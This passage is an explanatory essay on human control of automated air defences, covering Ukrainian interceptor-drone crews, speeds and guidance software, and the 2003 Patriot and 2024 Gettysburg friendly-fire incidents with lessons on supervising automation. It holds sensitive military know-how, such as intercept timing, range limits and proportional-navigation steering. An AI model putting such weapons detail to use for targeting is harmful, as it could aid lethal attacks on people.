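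Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive. They think the operator has to understand how the system picks targets, know the current situation, and be able to question the system's choice. A captain can meet the first condition in advance, but the second holds only if the situation has not changed since the captain last checked. That is plausible for 20 minutes over empty sea. Over a city, where fighters and rescue helicopters come and go, the same criteria would give much less control.

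Official assurances of human control often don't specify which kind they mean. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a person has to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx, but that could mean approving each burst or switching on automatic mode an hour earlier. The US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Hawley has seen an older requirement for "positive human control" come to mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". To learn what these phrases mean for a particular system, an official would need to ask which mode the crew uses, what the criteria are, when they expire, and how many seconds the operator has to stop a shot.

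## Using interceptor drones

Interceptor drones allow more human judgement than most air defence weapons, but they also need many people. An interceptor drone flies for minutes after launch, usually with a pilot watching through its camera, so a crew can launch at a doubtful target and decide later whether to hit it. A burst from a Phalanx gun, by comparison, reaches its target within seconds of the decision to fire. In the unit that Frontliner's *Sky hunters* describes, only the pilot can detonate the drone, and a drone that finds no target can return.

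### How a crew intercepts a drone

An interceptor crew has three or four members, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026). The pilot flies the interceptor, the navigator follows the target on radar, a technician prepares the launch and an engineer fits the warhead. Each crew covers a zone around a fixed radar, which tracks both the interceptor and the Russian drone.

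Interceptor crews spend most of their time waiting. In ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026), a pilot named Oleh says that to intercept his first Shahed, he arrived at eleven in the evening and left at five the next day, in temperatures down to −11°C. A crew near Kharkiv uses the wait to test and adjust interceptors it built itself (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

When the target comes close enough, the crew arms the drone and launches it. A multicopter, which takes off vertically on four rotors, can launch within a minute of being placed on the pad. A fixed-wing interceptor needs about 15 minutes of preparation, and reloading its catapult takes about another 15. Crews therefore use multicopters against groups of Shaheds and keep the fixed-wing type mainly for slow reconnaissance drones. Oleh launched when the Shahed was almost overhead, and says a pilot has about ten minutes for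 everything after take-off.

Launch timing matters because an interceptor's battery is small. The Sting, a multicopter, has a listed top speed of 343 km/h and a range of 25 km. If a propeller drone is 10 km away and flying directly away at 180 km/h, the Sting catches it in just under four minutes, after flying 21 km. With an 18 km head start, the Sting would have to fly 38 km, which is beyond its range. If the drone is approaching from 18 km away, they meet after about two minutes, when the Sting has flown 12 km. A crew in Vibe 107.6's *Meet the underground squad* judged a Shahed 18 km away to be too far and watched it fly on towards Izyum. Climbing uses more of the battery. One interceptor climbs a kilometre in 23 seconds, so it needs between one and a half and two minutes to reach a Shahed at an altitude of 4 to 5 km.

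The crew also has to maintain the radio link to the interceptor. In an underground bunker that Euromaidan Press visited, one soldier followed the target's coordinates on three monitors while another radioed compass directions to a colleague on the surface, who turned an antenna towards the interceptor.

Radar gives only a rough position, so the pilot still has to find the attacking drone by camera. If the radar updates every ten seconds, a propeller drone moves 500 metres between updates and a jet drone at 500 km/h moves 1.4 km. The camera on a typical interceptor can recognise a drone from about 600 metres. A pilot who flies to the last reported position may therefore see nothing, especially in cloud. An engineer in Ukrainska Pravda's *Downing Shaheds as a hobby* (2025) says the pilot flies above the Shahed and has to pick it out before it nears its target, where it speeds up.

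In the last seconds, the pilot aims for the warhead in the nose, because a Shahed that is only knocked off course can explode on the ground. *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms With 95% Kill Rate* quotes a pilot with the callsign "Hulk", who says about 90 per cent of his crew's successful attacks set off the warhead in the air. The crew also tries to let Shaheds pass populated areas before attacking. An engineer quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks setting off the warhead probably takes a charge of at least a kilogram. Many interceptors carry about half that, so a rate of 90 per cent may be unusual.

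| Step | Time | Common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a radar cue | Hours | The target flies low behind trees, or stays out of reach |
| Arm and launch | 30 seconds to 1 minute for a multicopter, about 15 minutes for a fixed-wing drone | The cue comes too late |
| Climb and fly to the target | About 2 to 7 minutes | The target is too fast, the battery runs low or the link drops |
| Find it by camera | Seconds to minutes | Cloud, darkness, or an out-of-date radar position |
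| Final approach from 600 metres | 3 to 13 seconds | The target swerves or the pilot misjudges the approach |
| Confirm the result | Up to several minutes | The target disappears from radar without a visible explosion |

The flight and approach times were calculated for a Sting. Hulk's crew once shot down 17 Shaheds in an hour and a half. That is one every 5.3 minutes, close to the six minutes per attempt in the earlier example of 20 crews. Hulk puts his crew's success rate at about 95 per cent. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of just over 60 per cent for missions in general.

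### Four interceptors compared

A catalogue by Butterworth-Hayes, who writes about the drone trade, lists dozens of models. The table combines the catalogue's figures with descriptions from *Better Late Than Never, US and Allies Race toward Ukrainian Counter-Shahed Tech* (2026), published by the American research institute FPRI.

| Interceptor | Top speed | Listed price | Guidance | What the software does |
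|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | 343 km/h | About $2,100 | Pilot, through goggles or a ground screen | The pilot does the aiming |
| P1-Sun | Up to 450 km/h | None given | Pilot, through a camera | No detail given |
| Octopus | Over 300 km/h | None given | Image recognition near the target | Finds the target in the picture and steers the last stretch |
| Merops | Over 280 km/h | None given | Largely automatic | Navigates, finds the target within sensor range and attacks, even under jamming |

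The first three are Ukrainian, and Octopus is a joint project with Britain. Merops comes from an American company that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded. On Ukraine's official online market, most interceptors cost between about $1,140 and $2,275, less than the $3,000 to $5,000 in the earlier cost comparison. That higher range may include warheads or other equipment.

Greater automation does not mean greater speed in this group. The piloted P1-Sun is much faster than the more automated Merops, though still slower than a 500 km/h jet drone. Militarnyi's *Signal Lost at 161 km/h* (2026) lists newer versions, the P1-Sun JetKiller and the Sting S, among the interceptors used against jet drones.

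### How onboard guidance works

Terminal guidance software takes over when the target is visible to the camera. To detect the target, a program trained on pictures of Shaheds searches each frame and draws a box around anything similar enough. The software then locks on, following the same object from frame to frame and ignoring others.

Next comes prediction. Two aircraft are on a collision course if the direction from one to the other stays constant while the distance shrinks. If the target drifts across the picture (after allowing for the interceptor's own turning), the interceptor is going to miss. A common steering rule, proportional navigation, corrects this with

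turn rate = N × rate of change of the direction to the target

where N is usually between 3 and 5. If the direction changes by 2 degrees a second and N is 3, the interceptor turns at 6 degrees a second. The software repeats this many times a second until impact. At the Sting's top speed, such a turn requires a sideways acceleration about equal to gravity, so a late correction may demand a sharper turn than the drone can make.

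Onboard software helps most when the interceptor closes on its target quickly. A Sting needs 13 seconds to reach a propeller drone from 600 metres behind, but only 2.6 seconds to meet a 500 km/h jet head-on from the same distance. If the video and the pilot's commands together take half a second to travel, the Sting and the jet get about 117 metres closer during the delay. Onboard software avoids this delay and can finish the attack if the link drops.

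Some products leave part of the approach to the pilot. The makers of the Zerov-8 say its software marks and tracks the target while the pilot chooses the direction of attack. Software that recognises shapes may lock on to another interceptor by mistake, and no steering method corrects that error. Similar software could guide a drone to a target on the ground.

Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told Reuters that Ukraine was developing automated guidance partly to work better in bad weather. But the commander of an interception company in the Nemesis brigade, whose callsign is "Varshava", told Ukrainska Pravda that weather may hold automation back. He wants more crews first, then an all-weather interceptor, "even if, at first, it is piloted". Varshava has the stronger case for thick cloud, because software can't recognise a target that the camera doesn't show, though it might spot a faint shape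 that a tired pilot misses.

### The system that automates "95%"

In June 2026, after a test in Kharkiv region, Ukraine announced an interceptor that combines terminal guidance with automatic flight to the target. After the operator selects a target and orders the attack, the system flies to the target, identifies it, tracks it and attacks, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), Fedorov describes the operator's part as one click. The developer, a member of the government's defence technology cluster Brave1, took less than a year to get from a prototype to combat.

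The ministry says the technology automates 95 per cent of the cycle "from launching the drone to destroying" the target, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. It could be a share of time (if the operator spends 18 seconds on a six-minute attempt, for example), a share of tasks (such as 19 out of 20), or a round number meaning "nearly all". It is also unclear what the other 5 per cent contains, because target selection presumably happens before launch and so falls outside the ministry's definition. The figure is not a success rate under any of these readings, since a system could automate 95 per cent of the work and still miss most of its targets.

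The ministry did not name the developer or disclose how many flights the interceptor made, how many targets it hit, in what weather, or whether any of the targets had a jet engine. The software identifies the target as the interceptor approaches, perhaps several minutes after the operator chose it. If another aircraft is closer by then, the operator needs a way to notice and call off the attack. The ministry did not mention one, and this is the most important gap for human control.

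In a May interview for *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* (Altman, 2026), the head of Brave1, Andrii Hrytseniuk, described a looser arrangement, in which Ukraine mostly keeps a human "on the loop" when it uses AI. He said that this hits far more Shaheds than waiting for human decisions, but gave no figures. A month earlier, the engineer quoted by CEPA had said that pilots flew most interceptors by hand. Hrytseniuk may have meant only the models with AI, or only the flight after launch. The system announced in June is semi-automatic when the operator chooses the target and, as far as the ministry describes it, automatic from then on.

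### Results so far

Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the Security Council. Zelensky put output at about 1,000 a day in January 2026, and Hrytseniuk said in May that Ukraine could make more than 2,000 a day. With a success rate of 60 per cent, the 2025 output could in theory have destroyed 60,000 drones, more than the 54,538 Shahed-family drones that Russia launched that year.

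The success rate depends on what counts as a mission. Suppose a unit launches 100 interceptors, 20 return without finding a target and 50 destroy one. The success rate is 50 per cent if every launch counts, but 62.5 per cent if only the 80 attacks count. The Security Council doesn't specify which measure it uses. Flights that find no target can be common, at least with reusable interceptors. A specialist from the Prytula Foundation, a charity that buys interceptors for the army, says one unit flew the same fixed-wing drone 50 times without finding a target.

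Interceptor drones accounted for 30 per cent of the Russian drones destroyed over Ukraine by the end of winter, according to Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of the Air Force (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). He later told Reuters that they accounted for 40 per cent of the long-range attack drones destroyed, up from about 25 per cent in winter. Hrytseniuk said in May that interceptors destroyed "the majority of Shaheds". Fedorov's figure of over 33,000 drones destroyed by interceptors in March includes drones at the front. Russia launched only about 6,500 long-range drones that month, so most of the 33,000 must have been smaller types.

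Jet drones get through more often than propeller drones. The table gives rates for all of Ukraine's defences together, including aircraft, missiles and guns.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones stopped | Other drones stopped | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day at the end of September | 84% | No figure | Air Force |
| October | 66% | 89% of conventional Shaheds | General Staff |
| 14–24 October | About 74% | No figure | Institute for the Study of War |
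| 22–28 November | 77% | 91%, decoys included | General Staff |

The September figure was a record, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). In October as a whole, Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). About a third of the jet-powered Shaheds got through.

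In the week of 22–28 November, Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126 jets, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) counts 255 jets that the defence did not shoot down and roughly 70 other drones that it did not neutralise. Jets were nearly 60 per cent of the launches but 78 per cent of the drones that got through. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 91 per cent neutralisation rate for other drones includes drones that jamming sent off course, and some of them were decoys. The following week, Ukraine neutralised about 82 per cent of all drones, and jets made up more than two thirds of the launches, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 900 реактивних «Шахедів»* (2026).

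These rates provide little information about interceptor drones in particular. Zelensky said in October that aircraft shoot down about 55 to 60 per cent of the jet drones. If he meant a share of all jet drones launched, aircraft made between 83 and 91 per cent of October's jet-drone kills, and all other weapons made the rest. If he meant a share of the kills, the other weapons made at least 40 per cent. Katola (2026), in *From laser to F-16 cannon*, counts six ways Ukraine brought down jet drones within 13 days in November.

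Nearly all the figures come from the Ukrainian side, and Reuters could not verify them independently. Terzi and Khomovska (2026), in a study of Ukraine's air defence based partly on interviews with serving personnel, warn that official data may be incomplete and that much of the relevant information is secret. Outsiders can sometimes confirm a hit from photographs of the damage, but they can rarely check how many drones Russia launched or which weapon stopped each one. A drone that no sensor detected may be missing from both the count of drones launched and the count of drones that got through.

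Published counts also conflict. In Air Force data for March compiled by a Ukrainian charity, more than 1,000 of about 6,500 drones got through, so the defence stopped less than 85 per cent. CEPA reports an official rate of 89.9 per cent for the same month, but that includes missiles. For October, the Institute for the Study of War's rate of 74 per cent over 11 days is hard to reconcile with the General Staff's 66 per cent for the whole month. If Russia launched about the same number every day, the rate on the other 20 days would have been about 62 per cent, yet the institute's figure for the preceding period was 77 per cent. One of the two organisations may count jammed drones while the other does not. A rise from 66 to 77 per cent between October and late November could therefore be partly a change in counting, although jet interception probably did improve.

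### Finding enough pilots

Cherevashenko said in February that Ukraine had no problem producing interceptors and that staffing was the biggest challenge. The Air Force was trying to recruit gamers and IT specialists. Reuters counts about a thousand crews. At three or four members each, that is 3,000 to 4,000 people, not counting relief shifts. *Four Years On* (2026), by the London defence institute RUSI, explains that Ukraine needs many short-range teams, spread deep behind the front and the border, because each covers only a small area.

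The success of interceptor drones depends partly on how well their pilots are trained. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that a pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 per cent of a drone mission's success. Military insiders in Euromaidan Press' *There are no good hands anymore* (2026) partly blame poor training for the fall in Ukraine's interception rate from almost 97 per cent in January 2025 to 83 per cent in December. Better Russian drones and tactics also contributed.

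Remote control lets a skilled pilot work where the need is greatest. Hrytseniuk says Ukrainian pilots can now fly interceptors from anywhere in the world, and Hulk shot down two Shaheds from about 500 km away. But someone on site still has to arm and launch each drone, so remote control reduces the need for pilots more than the need for crews.

Automation could let one operator direct several interceptors, but the number depends on what the operator has to do. If each interception takes six minutes and needs one minute of attention, for choosing the target and checking the result, an operator could run six at a time. But an operator who also has to watch every final approach, to stop a mistaken attack, could not handle two interceptors arriving within the same few seconds. The software could stagger the arrivals, or make each interceptor wait near the target for a second approval. An interceptor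 could wait while following a propeller drone, but hardly during the 2.6 seconds of a head-on approach to a jet. Anyone who claims that one person can control a whole swarm therefore needs to specify whether that person can still cancel each attack.

### Depending on Starlink

Long-distance control often runs through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, or Starshield, its military counterpart. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose the connection at high speed. Zelensky said it failed completely about two minutes after a drone passed 161 km/h. An interceptor has to fly faster than that to chase a Shahed. The Sting covers about 11 km in two minutes at top speed, so a short chase might succeed before the link fails, but a long one would not.

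*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Musk accused Ukraine in October of using civilian Starlink for lethal attacks and said this "loophole" was closed. He added that the use of Starshield was up to the American government. Zelensky said SpaceX denied imposing restrictions and blamed a technical problem, but he did not believe it. Two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place.

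It isn't clear where the Starshield restrictions apply. Zelensky said they applied along the front and in occupied areas, so crews could intercept jet-powered drones only once they were over Ukrainian-held land. Tests by the defence ministry and the armed forces found restrictions in occupied territory but none in Ukrainian-controlled territory, according to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield ускладнюють перехоплення російських дронів поблизу фронту* (2026).

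The disruption seems to have had little effect on the national interception rate. The Institute for the Study of War found that the rate for jet drones fell from 77 to about 74 per cent, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). Aircraft were already shooting down many of the jet drones, and many interceptor drones use ordinary radio. But aircraft are an expensive substitute for interceptor drones. About half of Ukraine's F-16s were abroad for repairs and maintenance in October, and RUSI considers it unsustainable for fighters to spend so many flying hours on drones.

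The maker of the Sting is rethinking air-launched interceptors because of the Starlink slowdown (Vivdych, 2026, *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors*). Its spokesman said that companies that rely more on Starlink were worried. He also pointed to interest in the European operator Eutelsat. More onboard software would also reduce the dependence on Starlink, because an interceptor that can fly to the target alone needs no link on the way, but the operator could then no longer call it back. Aborting whenever the link drops would prevent unsupervised attacks, but it would make the interceptor dependent on Starlink again.

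### Use outside Ukraine

The United States sent Merops to Ukraine in 2024 and later to the Middle East to protect its forces there during the war with Iran. Hrytseniuk says Merops owes its performance to advice from Ukrainian soldiers and experts. FPRI describes the United States and its Gulf allies as racing to bring in Ukrainian defences and expertise after an Iranian Shahed struck the US Navy's base in Bahrain. Ukrainian law had long impeded exports. When Altman asked Hrytseniuk about the current rules in May, he said he did not know them.

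Much of the new production in Europe is for Ukraine. Britain plans to mass-produce Octopus for the Ukrainian forces, and the German company Quantum Systems has an order for 15,000 interceptors for Ukraine's National Guard. The Danish company Terma is developing an autonomous interceptor with a Ukrainian partner. American troops and their allies have tested Merops in Poland.

Buying interceptor drones is easier than putting them to use. Hrytseniuk, who heads the cluster that supports their makers, told Altman that "interceptors themselves do nothing" without radars, navigation and control systems. He recommends at least ten types of interceptor, though his role gives him a reason to favour variety. LSE IDEAS wants Europe to set up large-scale training for drone crews.

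Ukraine's use of geography may be harder to copy, because it can place crews along hundreds of kilometres of a drone's route, while a Gulf state facing drones from across the water has much less depth. The nearest Ukrainian parallel is Odesa, where Shaheds arrive from the Black Sea. Small interceptors there protect only the last few kilometres, while larger fixed-wing ones patrol for hours and attack the drones they find. Gulf states would probably need more of the patrolling type, which is slower than a jet drone and has to share the air with other traffic for much longer than a small interceptor does.

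## Supervising an automatic system and avoiding friendly fire

Both automatic and semi-automatic modes rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. That safeguard was unreliable during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets within eleven days and may have come close to firing on a third. The investigations that followed are still among the best public evidence on how well people supervise these systems.

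### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

Late on 22 March, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

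The inquiry found that the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its path changed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

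US Central Command blamed the transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry, which listed eight contributing factors, is more convincing because narrower criteria or a short delay before firing might have saved the jet even with its transponder not working.

Published timings for this case differ widely. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while The Cove's *Lessons learned* reports three minutes between the first wrong label and the jet's destruction. The figures may measure different intervals. The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because of its weak link with headquarters. It doesn't specify the firing mode, but makes clear that the crew launched the missile.

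On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the Patriot system had identified the jet as hostile and that the battery's crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, which would mean nobody was supervising it. No public figure exists for how much time a supervisor would have had to intervene.

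The third case happened just after midnight on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier. One battery reported one of the jets as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre entered it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports made all three crews more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

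*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation based partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that the second battery's display showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. In its account, an officer at the command centre ordered the battery to bring up its launchers, and two missiles launched automatically. The crew could have opened a data page showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked it.

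Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. There was no Iraqi missile, so the two interceptors might have hit nothing, but each had its own seeker, which searched late in the flight for a target and found the F/A-18. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), suspects that nearby batteries were picking up one another's radar signals. He also thinks the homing system was faulty, because the interceptors turned a long way off course to reach the jet.

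Accounts differ on whether anyone approved this shot. In The Washington Post's summary, the command centre ordered the launch. Brookings cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, which found that an operator approved the system's recommendation without independently checking the available information. Hawley writes that the officer only meant to get ready, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley's version is the most likely, since it explains how an order to prepare led to a launch, and Riggs's sources described the same sequence in 2004. A human action allowed the system to fire, but probably nobody knowingly approved the shot.

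| Aircraft | What the display showed | Mode | Who or what fired | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | Not published | The crew, relying on the system's label | Under ten seconds or about a minute |
| F-16 | Hostile aircraft | Automatic, reportedly unattended | The Patriot did not fire | Not published |
| F/A-18 | Ballistic missile heading for the battery | Automatic | The system, after an order to ready the launchers | Seconds |

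Another crew stopped a mistaken engagement that night. On a battery's display about 100 miles to the south, the label for the other F/A-18 changed from "unknown" to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say the officers had orders to launch but examined the flight data first and held fire. They were further back and had more time. The next day, the battery that had shot down the first jet saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and was free to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. These cases suggest that people can catch false tracks if they have time or a recent reason to doubt the system.

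The crews could have had that reason earlier. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that needed to know. Before the war, Riggs watched false tracks appear on the screens of one battalion in Kuwait. The manufacturer's trainer there couldn't reproduce them for practice.

### What the investigations blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success, because batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It found three main causes of the friendly fire. First, the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, batteries had so little contact with other units that one could be "very much alone". Third,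 the Army had set the system to run largely automatically and trained its operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, given about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights. If the true number was two million, the two shootdowns amount to one per million observations. An error rate that seems negligible per observation can therefore still lead to deaths within a month. The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the IFF system and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft.

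The Army Research Laboratory calculated the rate per engagement instead of per flight. American Patriots made 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. The rate per engagement is still more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a recommendation to fire, while the rate per flight is more useful to a pilot.

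Hawley, who led the laboratory's assessment, traces the failures to what he calls "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes mislabelled tracks. The developers didn't fully fix this, and crews didn't learn about it in training. Crews practised set routines instead, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important crew positions. The Army's inquiry concluded that crews with such limited training should not be operating such a lethal system.

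Brookings describes a later Army manual that allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides when to fire. Crews may use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. But this rule depends on how the system classifies each target. In 2003, the system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so both would have been among the targets that crews usually engage automatically.

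A setting called Weapon Safe addresses this problem more directly. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how it prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly agrees to engage a track. Weapon Safe replaced the practice of holding launchers on standby, so bringing up the launchers no longer starts an engagement by accident. The operator still needs the time and skill to recognise a mislabelled track.

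### Why monitoring is harder than operating

An operator who runs each engagement by hand keeps checking speeds, heights and headings, and so learns what is happening. According to Hawley, automation removes much of this activity, but the operator is still expected to understand the situation when something goes wrong. Operators who are out of practice take longer to notice a fault and work out what to do about it. Operators of automated systems also have more indicators to watch, because these systems have more parts.

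Long quiet periods make supervision harder. An American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Real missiles were so rare in 2003 that most crews probably never fired at one. After a system has been right for months, checking it starts to seem unnecessary, even though those months may have included very few situations like the one that causes its next mistake.

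Knowing a little about AI may increase this kind of trust. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and varied whether the advice they received came from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and a short identification task is different from a night shift at a radar screen. But if soldiers respond similarly, a brief introductory course could make over-reliance worse.

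Hawley wants training to include difficult and ambiguous cases, with expert instructors and repeated practice, until operators understand how the software classifies tracks. He says operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army tends to move them on before then, so he wants crews to stay in their jobs longer. He also wants the Army to test each new system together with its crew, because testing the equipment alone gives a misleading picture of how the two will perform.

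The Army has acted on some of this. Trainees now practise cases like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's labels. Hawley's team also tried its training method with an operational unit and got good results. Units can now buy the additional equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. During a 2006 test of new Patriot software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", and in 2017 Hawley wrote that they still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

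Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects, yet much of his remedy is to prepare supervisors better. Training probably helps most when an operator has a minute or more and a way to get new information. When the operator has only a few seconds, it makes more sense to narrow the criteria for automatic fire or limit how long they apply. Hawley also warns against trusting the system too little. In a saturation attack with many ballistic missiles, operators who try to check everything could let missiles through.

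### Later losses

In December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at another. The cruiser was defending a carrier group against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it exploded. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

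The captain, rather than an automatic system, decided to fire, but his information came from faulty equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF system had failed repeatedly and that the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had problems too. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

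Observers aboard Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which would make any approaching track look suspicious. The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile. Someone on a radio circuit called "Stop shooting at us", but the carrier group's watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute.

Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they think a decision is wrong. According to Station HYPO's blog commentary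 *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, one operator may have correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system.

The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had little chance to learn how the group's aircraft usually returned. The Navy has since added training and spent more than $55 million to correct software faults in Aegis. The IFF problem also affected other ships. Human approval of each shot offers little protection if the person approving it doesn't know that the IFF has failed.

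Much less is known about the three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti fire brought down on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, without saying whether the missiles came from the ground or from aircraft. People familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites preliminary assessments that a single jet fired three missiles. By September, the Congressional Research Service listed all three losses as friendly fire, according to Valduga (2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*).

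If a fighter did shoot them down, the automatic mode of a ground battery was probably not the cause. The pilot may still have acted on a wrong label from a radar or a data link, but no public finding confirms this or rules it out. The same uncertainty applies to an American F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary assessment that another American aircraft targeted it by mistake after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats.

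### Checks a supervisor can run

A commander can measure how well a crew supervises the system before anyone shoots down a friendly aircraft. The simplest measure is the veto rate, the share of proposed or automatic engagements that the crew stops. A rate of zero over hundreds of engagements could mean that the system is very accurate or that the crew agrees to everything.

Even a reasonable-looking veto rate doesn't show that an operator is stopping the right engagements. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 engagements and ten are wrong. One operator stops six of the wrong ones and four correct ones. Another stops ten at random, which on average stops only 0.1 wrong engagements. Both have a veto rate of 1 per cent. Someone therefore has to review the vetoes afterwards, along with a sample of the approvals, using information that wasn't available at the time. This requires working data recorders,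 and according to Riggs, none worked in the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown.

Drills with planted false tracks test the crew more directly. The Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises", so the crew shouldn't know when a false track will appear. The drill also needs realistic missile tracks, because otherwise a crew could pass by never firing. Some drills should also disable the IFF system without warning, to see how long the crew takes to notice. Crews should do these drills in a simulator, or at least on a battery whose launchers can't fire.

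Showing that a crew is reliable takes many trials. A crew that catches all 20 planted tracks could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such tracks, at 95 per cent confidence. The crew would have to catch 59 in a row to show that it misses fewer than 5 per cent. With two planted tracks a week, that takes nearly seven months, by which time some of the crew may have moved to other jobs. A good score also covers only the kinds of false track that trainers know how to create.

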